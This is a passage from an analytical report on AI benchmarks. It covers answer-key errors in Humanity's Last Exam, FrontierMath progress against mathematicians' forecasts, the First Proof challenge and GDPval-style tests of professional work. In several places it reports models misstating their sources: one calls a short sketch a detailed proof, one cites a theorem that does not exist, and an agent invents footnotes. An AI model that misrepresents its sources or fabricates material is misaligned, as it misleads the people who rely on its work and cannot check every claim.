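However, Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used models' answers as evidence of where the keys might be wrong. An expert who sees that several models agree on a different answer may be inclined to accept it, even though models can share a mistake. Some of the gain could therefore come from moving the keys closer to models' answers. The team tried to prevent this by leaving every decision to human experts. Their method also suggests an easy way to improve any failure filter, which is to send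 a question back to its author to recheck whenever the models agree with one another but not with the key.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, added a newer version called HLE-Diamond to its main index. According to the company's methodology, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made it by cleaning and refining the original questions with help from researchers. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. It does not seem to have a published error rate yet.

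### From 8% to 74%

| Model | Score | Version of the exam | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | 8.0% | Original, 2,500 questions | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 21.6% | Original, 2,500 questions | No |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 25.3% | Original, 2,500 questions | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 68% | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 74.2% | Original | Yes |

The organisers obtained the first three scores themselves, in the same way, so those can be compared with one another. Of the other two, Artificial Analysis reported the score for Opus 5.5 when it announced version 5 of its index in October 2026, and Anthropic reported the score for Fable 5.2 when it announced that model in November.

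The table can't show whether Fable 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5 at this kind of question. Fable had tools, which help with calculations and may help with finding facts. Opus had no tools, but it answered a set of questions whose answer key had fewer errors. Comparing either model with o1 has the same problems.

Smaller differences in questions and grading can also make score comparisons misleading. Artificial Analysis has older results for 2,158 questions without images, and it warns that these are not comparable with HLE-Diamond, which includes 272 questions with images. A model that cannot process images still has to answer those 272 from the text alone. The organisers originally used o3-mini to decide whether an answer matched the key, while Artificial Analysis now uses a newer OpenAI model. When Artificial Analysis improved its grading of several tests in August 2026, including this one,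 scores rose slightly although the models had not changed.

Contamination is the more serious worry, because the questions and answers have been online since early 2025. A large difference between a model's scores on the public and private questions would be a warning sign.

Still, most of the rise must be real. Cleaner answer keys added 7 to 10 points in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, while Opus 5.5 is about 60 points above o1 without any tools. The filter can't explain the rise either. It lowered the scores of late-2024 models, but their scores on the finished exam already included whatever they regained through luck, which was 8% at most.

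The remaining failures are harder to interpret. Suppose that 15.4% of the original answer keys are wrong, as the organisers' audit suggests, and that models always miss those questions. Wrong keys would then account for about a sixth of o1's failures, since it failed 92% of the exam, but about 60% of Fable 5.2's, since it failed only 25.8%. If a quarter of the questions were faulty, they would account for nearly all of Fable 5.2's failures, though a model will match some wrong keys by luck or because it has seen them. Using the exam to find out what models can't do now requires checking the answer key first.

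Wrong answer keys also distort a second result from the Nature paper. The organisers asked each model to rate its confidence and found that most gave high ratings to wrong answers. This overconfidence was often real, since o1 was wrong far more often than faulty keys could explain. But a model that gives a correct answer with high confidence also looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or the key.

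The organisers also sorted the answers of several reasoning models by length. Accuracy rose with length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell, which they take as a sign that more reasoning is not always better. But the drop may occur only because models give their longest answers to the questions that are hardest for them. A proper test would give the same model different token limits on the same questions.

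### Why testers still use failure filters

Without the filter, reviewers would have had up to 57,000 more questions to read. At three to five minutes each, reading them once would have taken 2,850 to 4,750 hours, most of it spent on questions the models could already answer.

A test full of such questions would also be bad at distinguishing between models. If every leading model solved 90% of the questions on an exam, and two models solved 20% and 60% of the rest, their overall scores would be 92% and 96%, which makes a big difference in ability look small. The exam would need to be ten times as long as a filtered one to have as many useful questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index because the best models had become too good at it.

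For Google DeepMind's exam of simple questions, by contrast, Kelly and colleagues looked for tasks where a model's failure would be surprising. Anyone can check the answers, so errors in the answer key should be rare, but the test separates the top models only when they have to succeed repeatedly.

A gentler filter can avoid some of the damage. Artificial Analysis made a harder version of CritPt, a test of 70 research problems in physics, by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had all solved on each of five attempts. This keeps any problem that a model missed once by chance, but it also keeps the many that models solve only some of the time, which are useful for comparing models. The share of problems with wrong answer keys can't grow by much either. If 5% of the original problems had wrong keys, about 9% of the remaining 40 would.

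So the usual reason for keeping only questions that models failed is a good one when the score is used to compare models. If two models take the same version of Humanity's Last Exam under the same conditions, the one with a clearly higher score is very probably better at hard academic questions with short answers. Errors in the answer key lower both scores, usually by similar amounts.

The exam contains almost no questions that the models of late 2024 could reliably answer, so it can't show whether a newer model has got worse at the ones they could, and a change since then will nearly always look like progress.

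The exam cannot measure how far models are from experts. The organisers wrote in Nature that the low scores showed a marked gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they did not report a score for people taking the exam. Choosing whom to test would be hard because the questions cover more than a hundred subjects. The author of a question gets it right by definition, but the audits show that other experts in the field sometimes fail to get it right.

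The filter makes it even harder to compare fields. Suppose models can answer 95% of the questions that experts submit in one subject and 20% in another. The filter removes all the questions they can answer, so the same models score close to zero in both subjects, although they are nearly at the experts' level in the first and far behind in the second. To tell the two subjects apart, a reader would need to know how many questions the filter removed in each, but the organisers published only the overall total.

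The exam also has very few questions on a single field such as linguistics. The humanities and social sciences together make up 9% of it, or about 225 questions, while mathematics makes up 41%.

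## Mathematicians' judgements of what AI could not solve

Mathematics makes up a large part of Humanity's Last Exam, but FrontierMath is a harder test devoted entirely to the subject. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched it in November 2024 and asked some of the world's best-known mathematicians about the problems. They expected it to take years for AI to solve them, but AI models solved most of them in less than two years.

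### From 2% to 94% on FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred problems for *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Each had to be new and unpublished, and a specialist would typically need hours or days to solve it. The answer had to be checkable by computer, such as a large whole number or a matrix, and a guess had to have less than a 1% chance of being right. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and shortcuts. A second review of a random sample still found errors in about one problem in 20, well below the rates that audits found in Humanity's Last Exam.

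Epoch AI tested six models, giving them plenty of time and letting them write and run code. None solved more than 2% of the problems. Besiroglu and colleagues correctly took this as evidence of "a substantial gap" between AI and mathematicians at the time.

| Date | Best reported score |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% |
| Around the end of 2024 (o3) | 24% |
| September 2025 (GPT-5) | 25% |
| End of 2025 | 41% |
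| September 2026 | 94% |

The scores for o3 and for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI. The GPT-5 score comes from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), and the last score comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Epoch AI has revised the problem set over time, so small differences between scores mean little. If one problem in 20 still had a wrong answer in the key, even a perfect solver would score only about 95%.

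By July 2025 Epoch AI had added a fourth tier of 50 problems, designed as short research projects. It thought some of them might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". The best model at the time, o4-mini, scored 6.3% on the tier, according to Wolf (2025). By May 2026 a system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) had solved 23 of the 48 problems that were not public. This does not prove Epoch AI wrong, because it had said only that some of the problems might remain unsolved for decades.

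Contamination could have helped OpenAI's models, because the company commissioned and owns 300 of the original problems and has had access to nearly all their solutions. But contamination can't explain all the progress, because Epoch AI's staff entered the fourth-tier problems into the AI co-mathematician themselves, and the system's developers never saw them.

### What mathematicians expected

Besiroglu and colleagues quote Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as calling the problems he had seen "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, solving them without a real specialist would take someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with an AI and algebra software. Wolf quotes his prediction that the hardest of the original problems would "resist AIs for several years". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist,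 said the problems "looked like things I had no idea how to solve", but that none was really in his area.

A mathematician who later wrote problems for FrontierMath's fourth tier recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people expected machines to score no more than 5% on the benchmark for years. Machines scored above 5% within months.

Epoch AI also interviewed Tao, Gowers and a third Fields medallist, Richard Borcherds, about AI doing research. Borcherds guessed that it would overtake people in about ten years. He put little weight on claims that AI could never do some kinds of mathematics, because strong chess players had told him that computers would soon stop improving at chess, and they never did. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years.

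Less than two years later, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics". Its example is the unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. If Tao meant solving a research problem that somebody else has posed, he was wrong. But Epoch AI's question was about automating most of mathematical research, which includes deciding what to work on. If he meant that, his forecast has not failed yet.

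In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three people who announced FrontierMath, odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%. *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (Marginal Revolution, February 2026) quoted him as saying that he now expected to lose.

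In July 2025, after AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether this meant an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. He answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Litt's reasoning was more careful than his answer suggests, since he had also written that the obstacles to AI research might soon be overcome.

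### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts of it. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that anything they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

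Some of these forecasts come from a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
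| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | More than 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

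The question about fluid flow is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

His FrontierMath forecast was bolder than most people's, but the score still passed it within five months. He expected 97% in 2030. The outcomes of his other formal forecasts mostly fell within the ranges he had given, though he may have been too optimistic about revenue. He did not score mathematicians as a group.

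Epoch AI reports on a survey from around the start of 2025 in which 421 people predicted AI progress over the coming year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test and somewhat too high for a programming test. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

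Others expected too much. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

### Ten Erdős problems with solutions in the literature

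In October 2025 OpenAI staff made the opposite mistake and announced an achievement that had not happened. The claim involved problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of them before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had been collecting them on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős had stated some of them unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

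According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post. Finding those papers was useful, since Bloom had missed them, but it was a success at searching the literature. A mathematician who only checked the proofs would have found nothing wrong with them, so catching the mistake required knowing how the list had been made.

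An AI system called Aristotle solved one of Bloom's open problems a few months later. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains the proof, which Aristotle found on its own and wrote in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean guarantees that the proof is valid, but the claim that it is new relies on a literature search, which found no earlier solution.

Bloom has since helped to build a test from the remaining problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* selects 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. No person has solved the other 66 either, so the model's failure on them is not a capability gap.

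### First Proof: questions from unpublished research

For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) looked for questions whose answers a model could not find online and no one could check without reading a proof. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research, each of which they had solved with an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. In February 2026 they posted the questions and encrypted solutions online, and gave everyone about a week to try the questions with any AI system.

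The contributors had already tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the ten questions. In their comments, they judged the models' best answers right on two questions and roughly right on a third. Tamara Kolda considered the best answer to the tenth question better than her own solution. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an earlier paper, which the model had not cited.

Other answers failed in ways that probably only a specialist would notice. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process with a particular long-run behaviour and had ruled out trivial constructions. The models gave her a standard recipe that can produce any long-run behaviour by building it into the rules. Martin Hairer found that GPT-5.2 Pro had relied on a note from his website and had described the note's short sketch as a detailed proof.

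OpenAI tried the questions with an unreleased model and at first thought that six of its ten answers were probably right. It later withdrew its claim about the second question, citing the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI now says that at least five answers have a high chance of being correct. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also reports about five correct answers for OpenAI, and about six for Google's Aletheia system, with experts split over one of them. In little more than a week, the number of questions that AI seemed able to solve rose from two or three to at least five. Different models and more elaborate attempts probably both contributed.

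There was also a dispute about who had done the work. OpenAI's researchers had given their model "expert feedback" from mathematicians, while First Proof called for answers without human mathematical help. Scientific American reports that Williams asked how anyone could then distinguish the human contribution from the AI's. Most of the answers other people submitted looked convincing but were nonsense.

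Even a correct proof can be hard to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's answers to the seventh question, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error. Mathematicians in the field take for granted a condition that the question does not state. Without that condition, an AI checker can reject a sound step and miss the real error.

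### The second batch

For the next round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that university teams had built around public models. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new questions without human help. The referees did not know which system had written each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

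| System | Answers that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems solved seven of the ten questions. ProofCouncil and Moonshot both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil solved two questions that the model had failed when run alone, but OpenAI server errors prevented it from answering question six, which the model alone had solved. Moonshot solved the same five questions as the model alone, at about 41 times the cost. A software fault corrupted some of Momus's runs, so its low score is weak evidence about the model it used.

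The organisers had kept only questions that several leading models failed in a late-April trial that allowed 30 minutes per attempt. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not in the trial, solved half of them about a month later. Someone who knew only the trial results could easily have reported ten capability gaps.

The test didn't measure how the models compared with top mathematicians, though Nature may be right in concluding that they fell short. The contributors chose questions they had already solved, and no other mathematicians attempted all ten under the same conditions. OpenAI said that a whole department with the right expertise might solve many of the first batch of questions in a week.

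### Good at judging proofs, poor at predicting progress

First Proof relied on mathematicians to judge whether an argument was right, and they did this well. The editors' summaries for the second batch record no case in which referees disagreed about whether an answer should pass. The closest was on the eighth question, where they debated whether one answer needed major revisions or should be rejected outright, and it would have failed either way. The referees also spotted subtle faults. In its attempted proof for the fourth question, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the question, but the paper contains no such theorem.

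Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS, however, that one of the main findings was how hard the answers were to check. The answers tended to explain easy steps in great detail and difficult ones only briefly.

Predicting how long AI will keep failing requires different knowledge. Mathematicians know how hard a problem is for people, and this turns out to be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The contributors to the second batch had to describe the difficulty of their questions in advance, so their statements can be compared with the results:

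| Question | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, operator algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random processes | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

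The easiest question for people was also the easiest for AI, but the other questions show little pattern. Two systems gave essentially flawless answers to the question that had taken two mathematicians months, but none could answer the one that had taken Guth a few days of full-time work. Six questions are too few to settle the matter, but they are the most direct evidence for any of the explanations.

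Knowing the literature around a question seems to help more. Richard Schwartz had adapted the second question from a problem that took him about four years to solve. He predicted that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his published one was relevant and translate it. Three systems solved the question, all by translating his proof.

Forecasters may also have misread the trend. When Todd made his forecast in August 2025, the best FrontierMath score had barely moved since o3, so 32% by the end of 2026 looked reasonable. He says he also treated scores as if they rose in a straight line. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so rapid improvement can be easy to miss when scores are low. Todd reports that his forecasts improved once he corrected for this. Among the 421 forecasters, many of those who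 explained their answers had also extrapolated from trends, which offers some support for this explanation. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, and nobody asked Tao or Gowers to predict a score on a particular date.

A third explanation is the format of the problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that problems with a single checkable answer usually need different skills from writing a proof. A mathematician who imagines having to prove everything could therefore overestimate how long AI will take to solve them. This may help explain the early rise in FrontierMath scores, but by 2026 AI systems were also writing valid proofs that answered research questions.

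## Professional work written and graded by practitioners

Tests of professional work rely on practitioners to write the tasks and decide what counts as good, because a sales report or a set of slides rarely has one correct version. Mathematicians, by contrast, can settle most arguments about an AI's answer by reading the proof.

OpenAI released the best known of these tests, GDPval, in September 2025. In *GDPVAL*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe choosing 44 occupations with high total wages and mainly computer-based work from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. OpenAI published 220 of them, which take a professional just under seven hours on average. Scores started much higher than on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because GDPval did not share that exam's requirement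 that questions stump AI models.

### A stage plan for a touring band

*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, by Artificial Analysis, includes one of the tasks in full. The audio technician of a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan for each venue. The brief describes five musicians and what each needs. For example, the drummer sings and wants a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position, and the bass player also plays an accordion that needs its own connection box. The plan has to show the microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

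A practitioner in the same occupation then reads the brief and compares the model's plan with an expert's, both unlabelled, and picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI ran each model three times on every published task and had three people grade each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. Suppose the graders prefer the model's stage plan four times, prefer the expert's four times and call one tie. The model's win-or-tie rate is five out of nine, or 56%, although neither side did better. So when graders call any ties, a model needs a win-or-tie rate above 50% to match the expert.

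People who repeat this result can easily leave out the ties. Dan Shipper, founder of the media company Every, wrote in *Smuggled Intelligence* (Every, 2025) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was better than human experts 49% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues report 47.6%, including ties.

The human work in each comparison also came from one person, the expert who wrote the brief and so knew exactly what they had meant by it. OpenAI had accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied. A model that loses to such an expert may still do better than an average practitioner, but OpenAI did not test this.

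### From 48% to 85%

| Model | Reported | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The GPT-5.2 score is from Arora's review, *GDPVAL* (2025), and the three April 2026 scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder questions, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5, so gaps of two or three points mean little here.

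In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed results on GDPval-AA instead of GDPval. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the company gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's tasks, but Artificial Analysis compares the models' work with each other's and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model rated *d* points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866, so it should beat a model rated 1600 about 82% of the time. The next two models, from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, were within ten points of it. Since the margin of error is about 25 points, any of the three could be the best. The comparisons include no human work, so the ratings can't show how any model compares with an expert.

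### Lost comparisons and unusable work

A model's work can lose to an expert's and still be good enough for a client to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other practitioners to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis. In another 23%, the new grader thought the model's version was better. In the rest, just under half, the grader found the work good enough to use but weaker than the expert's.

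GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and about 29% of those losses involved unusable work, so roughly 18% of its output was unusable. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because nobody re-examined the comparisons it won. Still, reading 61% as the share of tasks GPT-5 could not do would overstate the problem about threefold.

Some of the losses came from how OpenAI had run the model. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling it to turn every page into an image and check it, and the squares disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could already inspect its pages before the new prompt, but did so only 15% of the time, compared with 97% afterwards.

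Appearance matters to these graders, who liked Claude Opus 4.1 for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy, and Claude came first. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude had a win rate of 48% on slides but 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. Plain-text tasks come from different occupations than slide tasks, though, so layout may not fully explain the difference.

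### The same model at 85% and 13%

OpenAI's own launch tables show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Match or beat one expert's deliverable | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long workflows in 55 professional fields | 46.9% |
| Management consulting (OpenAI's internal test) | Complete consulting tasks | 31.3% |
| GDP.pdf | Meet detailed criteria using long professional documents | 26% |
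| AutomationBench | Carry out work across business applications | 12.9% |

The low scores do not contradict the high one. Each test has different tasks and a different pass mark.

AI models have had some of their lowest scores on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It has 240 projects that freelancers had done for real clients, including animations, architectural drawings and small games. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, an agent called Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 met it on 1.7%. That same autumn, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in 39% of GDPval comparisons. Those systems are now out of date, so their scores are no guide to how current models would do.

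The kind of work explains part of the difference. Many of the freelance projects need video, audio or 3D software, which the agents of 2025 handled badly, while most GDPval deliverables are documents, spreadsheets or slides. The projects are also longer. Half took the freelancer more than 11 hours, compared with a median of five hours for GDPval's published tasks. A client will also reject an entire animation if one file is corrupted.

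Mercor grades its APEX tests with rubrics instead of an expert's deliverable. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, APEX-1 has 400 tasks for four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a big law firm, and primary care doctor. Experts write the rubrics, an AI model checks the work against each criterion, and the main result is an average score. GPT-5 led the first version in 2025 with 64%. APEX-Agents has 240 longer tasks in which the model works across several applications, and Mercor reports the percentage it passes in a single attempt. The best model passed 24% when Mercor launched the test in January 2026.

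A model's average score across criteria will nearly always be higher than the share of tasks it completes in full. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently. Its average rubric score is 95%, but it meets all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A model that meets each criterion 80% of the time meets all 20 about 1% of the time. Scores on whole tasks can also jump after a small improvement on each criterion. Going from 95% to 99% per criterion raises the rate of complete success from 36% to 82%.

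Rubrics can also score work too highly, because they cover only the mistakes their writers thought of. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, gives no credit to a document that contains an important fabrication, even if it meets every criterion.

The effect of the pass mark is clearest when the same work is judged against several. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI work from people with experience of the job. For a task that takes a person an hour, their fitted curves imply that 63% of the outputs were usable without edits, 52% were at least of average quality, and 28% were superior. These figures pool more than 40 models, some of them small or old, so the best models would do better against each pass mark.

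GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, has harder and less varied tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%. They think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP, because revenue from the most advanced models will come from a few fields such as chip design and finance, and they leave out government, real estate and insurance. That is a reasonable way to build a test for comparing the newest models, but it makes the 12% a poor estimate of how much ordinary office work AI can do.

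### Who makes the tests

Mercor sells the work of experts, and its APEX benchmark measures how far models fall short of them. Low scores therefore help promote Mercor's main product. But if scores never rose, developers might doubt that the experts' work was worth paying for, so Mercor benefits most when the gap looks large but closable.

This arrangement is common. The data companies Surge AI and micro1 have made or helped to make professional tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that 14 data companies helped to produce the 206 tasks in GDPx. OpenAI also has an interest in the results of GDPval, because it built the test and sells models that now do well on it, although a competitor's model ranked first in the initial results.

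This makes independent reruns valuable, though it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of APEX-Agents. A rerun can reveal a mistake in how Mercor ran a model, but not a bias in Mercor's choice of tasks.

### Why experts still have their jobs

By February 2026, models had matched experts on GDPval, while their effects on the economy remained limited. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes this gap to how people build benchmarks. Testers need tasks they can run often and grade quickly, so they choose clean, self-contained ones, and success on those does not carry over to messy work.

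To look at messier work, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over three parts of his own job:

- Claude Code built an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The page worked, but many of its predictions were wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
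- ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied an article from Google Docs to the newsletter's website, but invented the footnotes.

He gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. He spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task and did not try to get the AI's best performance, so the failures are weak evidence of capability gaps. They are better evidence of what a well-informed user could get from AI in early 2026 without much effort.

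His argument about bottlenecks does not depend on those failures. If a model learns to write good questions for a podcast, the host's job becomes asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. He expects AI to remove the last bottlenecks eventually, but thinks that anyone who equates a job with a list of tasks will predict automation too early.

GDPval's own figures show how checking can become a bottleneck. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't good enough:

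expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, so it took about four and a half minutes. Its win rate was 39%, so the expert would have to redo the other 61% of tasks, and the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% and everything else unchanged, the speed-up is 2.3 times. Even a model that never lost would raise it to only 3.6 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each task.

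The estimate is crude. Experts would presumably get quicker at reviewing, and much of the work judged worse than an expert's is still usable. The estimate also leaves out the damage from a disastrous mistake that nobody catches.

Epoch AI was probably too quick, however, to conclude that GDPval had failed as an early indicator of automation. Patwardhan and colleagues had proposed testing abilities directly because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. GPT-5.2 had reached parity only two months before Epoch AI published its criticism, so Patwardhan and colleagues would also have predicted no visible economic effects by then.

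Later evidence weakly supports the benchmark. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared GDPval gains with changes in how businesses used the company's models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the most advanced models faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. Greater use also doesn't necessarily mean more automation, since people may be sending more requests because they have found more work to do.

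### The expert behind the brief

Shipper accepts that AI is progressing quickly, but he reads GDPval as a sign that people will have more work to do alongside AI. He argues that the tests contain a hidden layer of human intelligence, supplied by the experts who prepare the tasks. Before anyone could draw the stage plan, somebody had to know that the venue would need one, ask each musician what they wanted, and write the answers into the brief that the model received.

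OpenAI's quality control made the briefs more complete than the instructions most managers write. A reviewer had to confirm that another practitioner could do each task with the information provided, and graders considered 89% of the published tasks well specified.

To test how much context mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

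This supports Shipper, but it doesn't show a capability gap, because no practitioners attempted the shortened tasks. An audio technician who got half the brief would draw a worse plan too. The technician would phone the drummer for the missing details, but GPT-5 had nobody to ask. A fairer experiment would give people and models the same short brief and a client who answers questions, then compare the results.

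His point applies more to some jobs than to others. A senior consultant spends much of the week deciding what the client needs, whereas a junior analyst often receives a detailed brief and so is closer to the model's position. Experts' share of the work may also shrink if models learn to collect context themselves. OpenAI advertises GPT-5.6 as able to work from the messy material in a company's messages and files, though that is a sales claim, not a test against humans.

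### When the experts disagree

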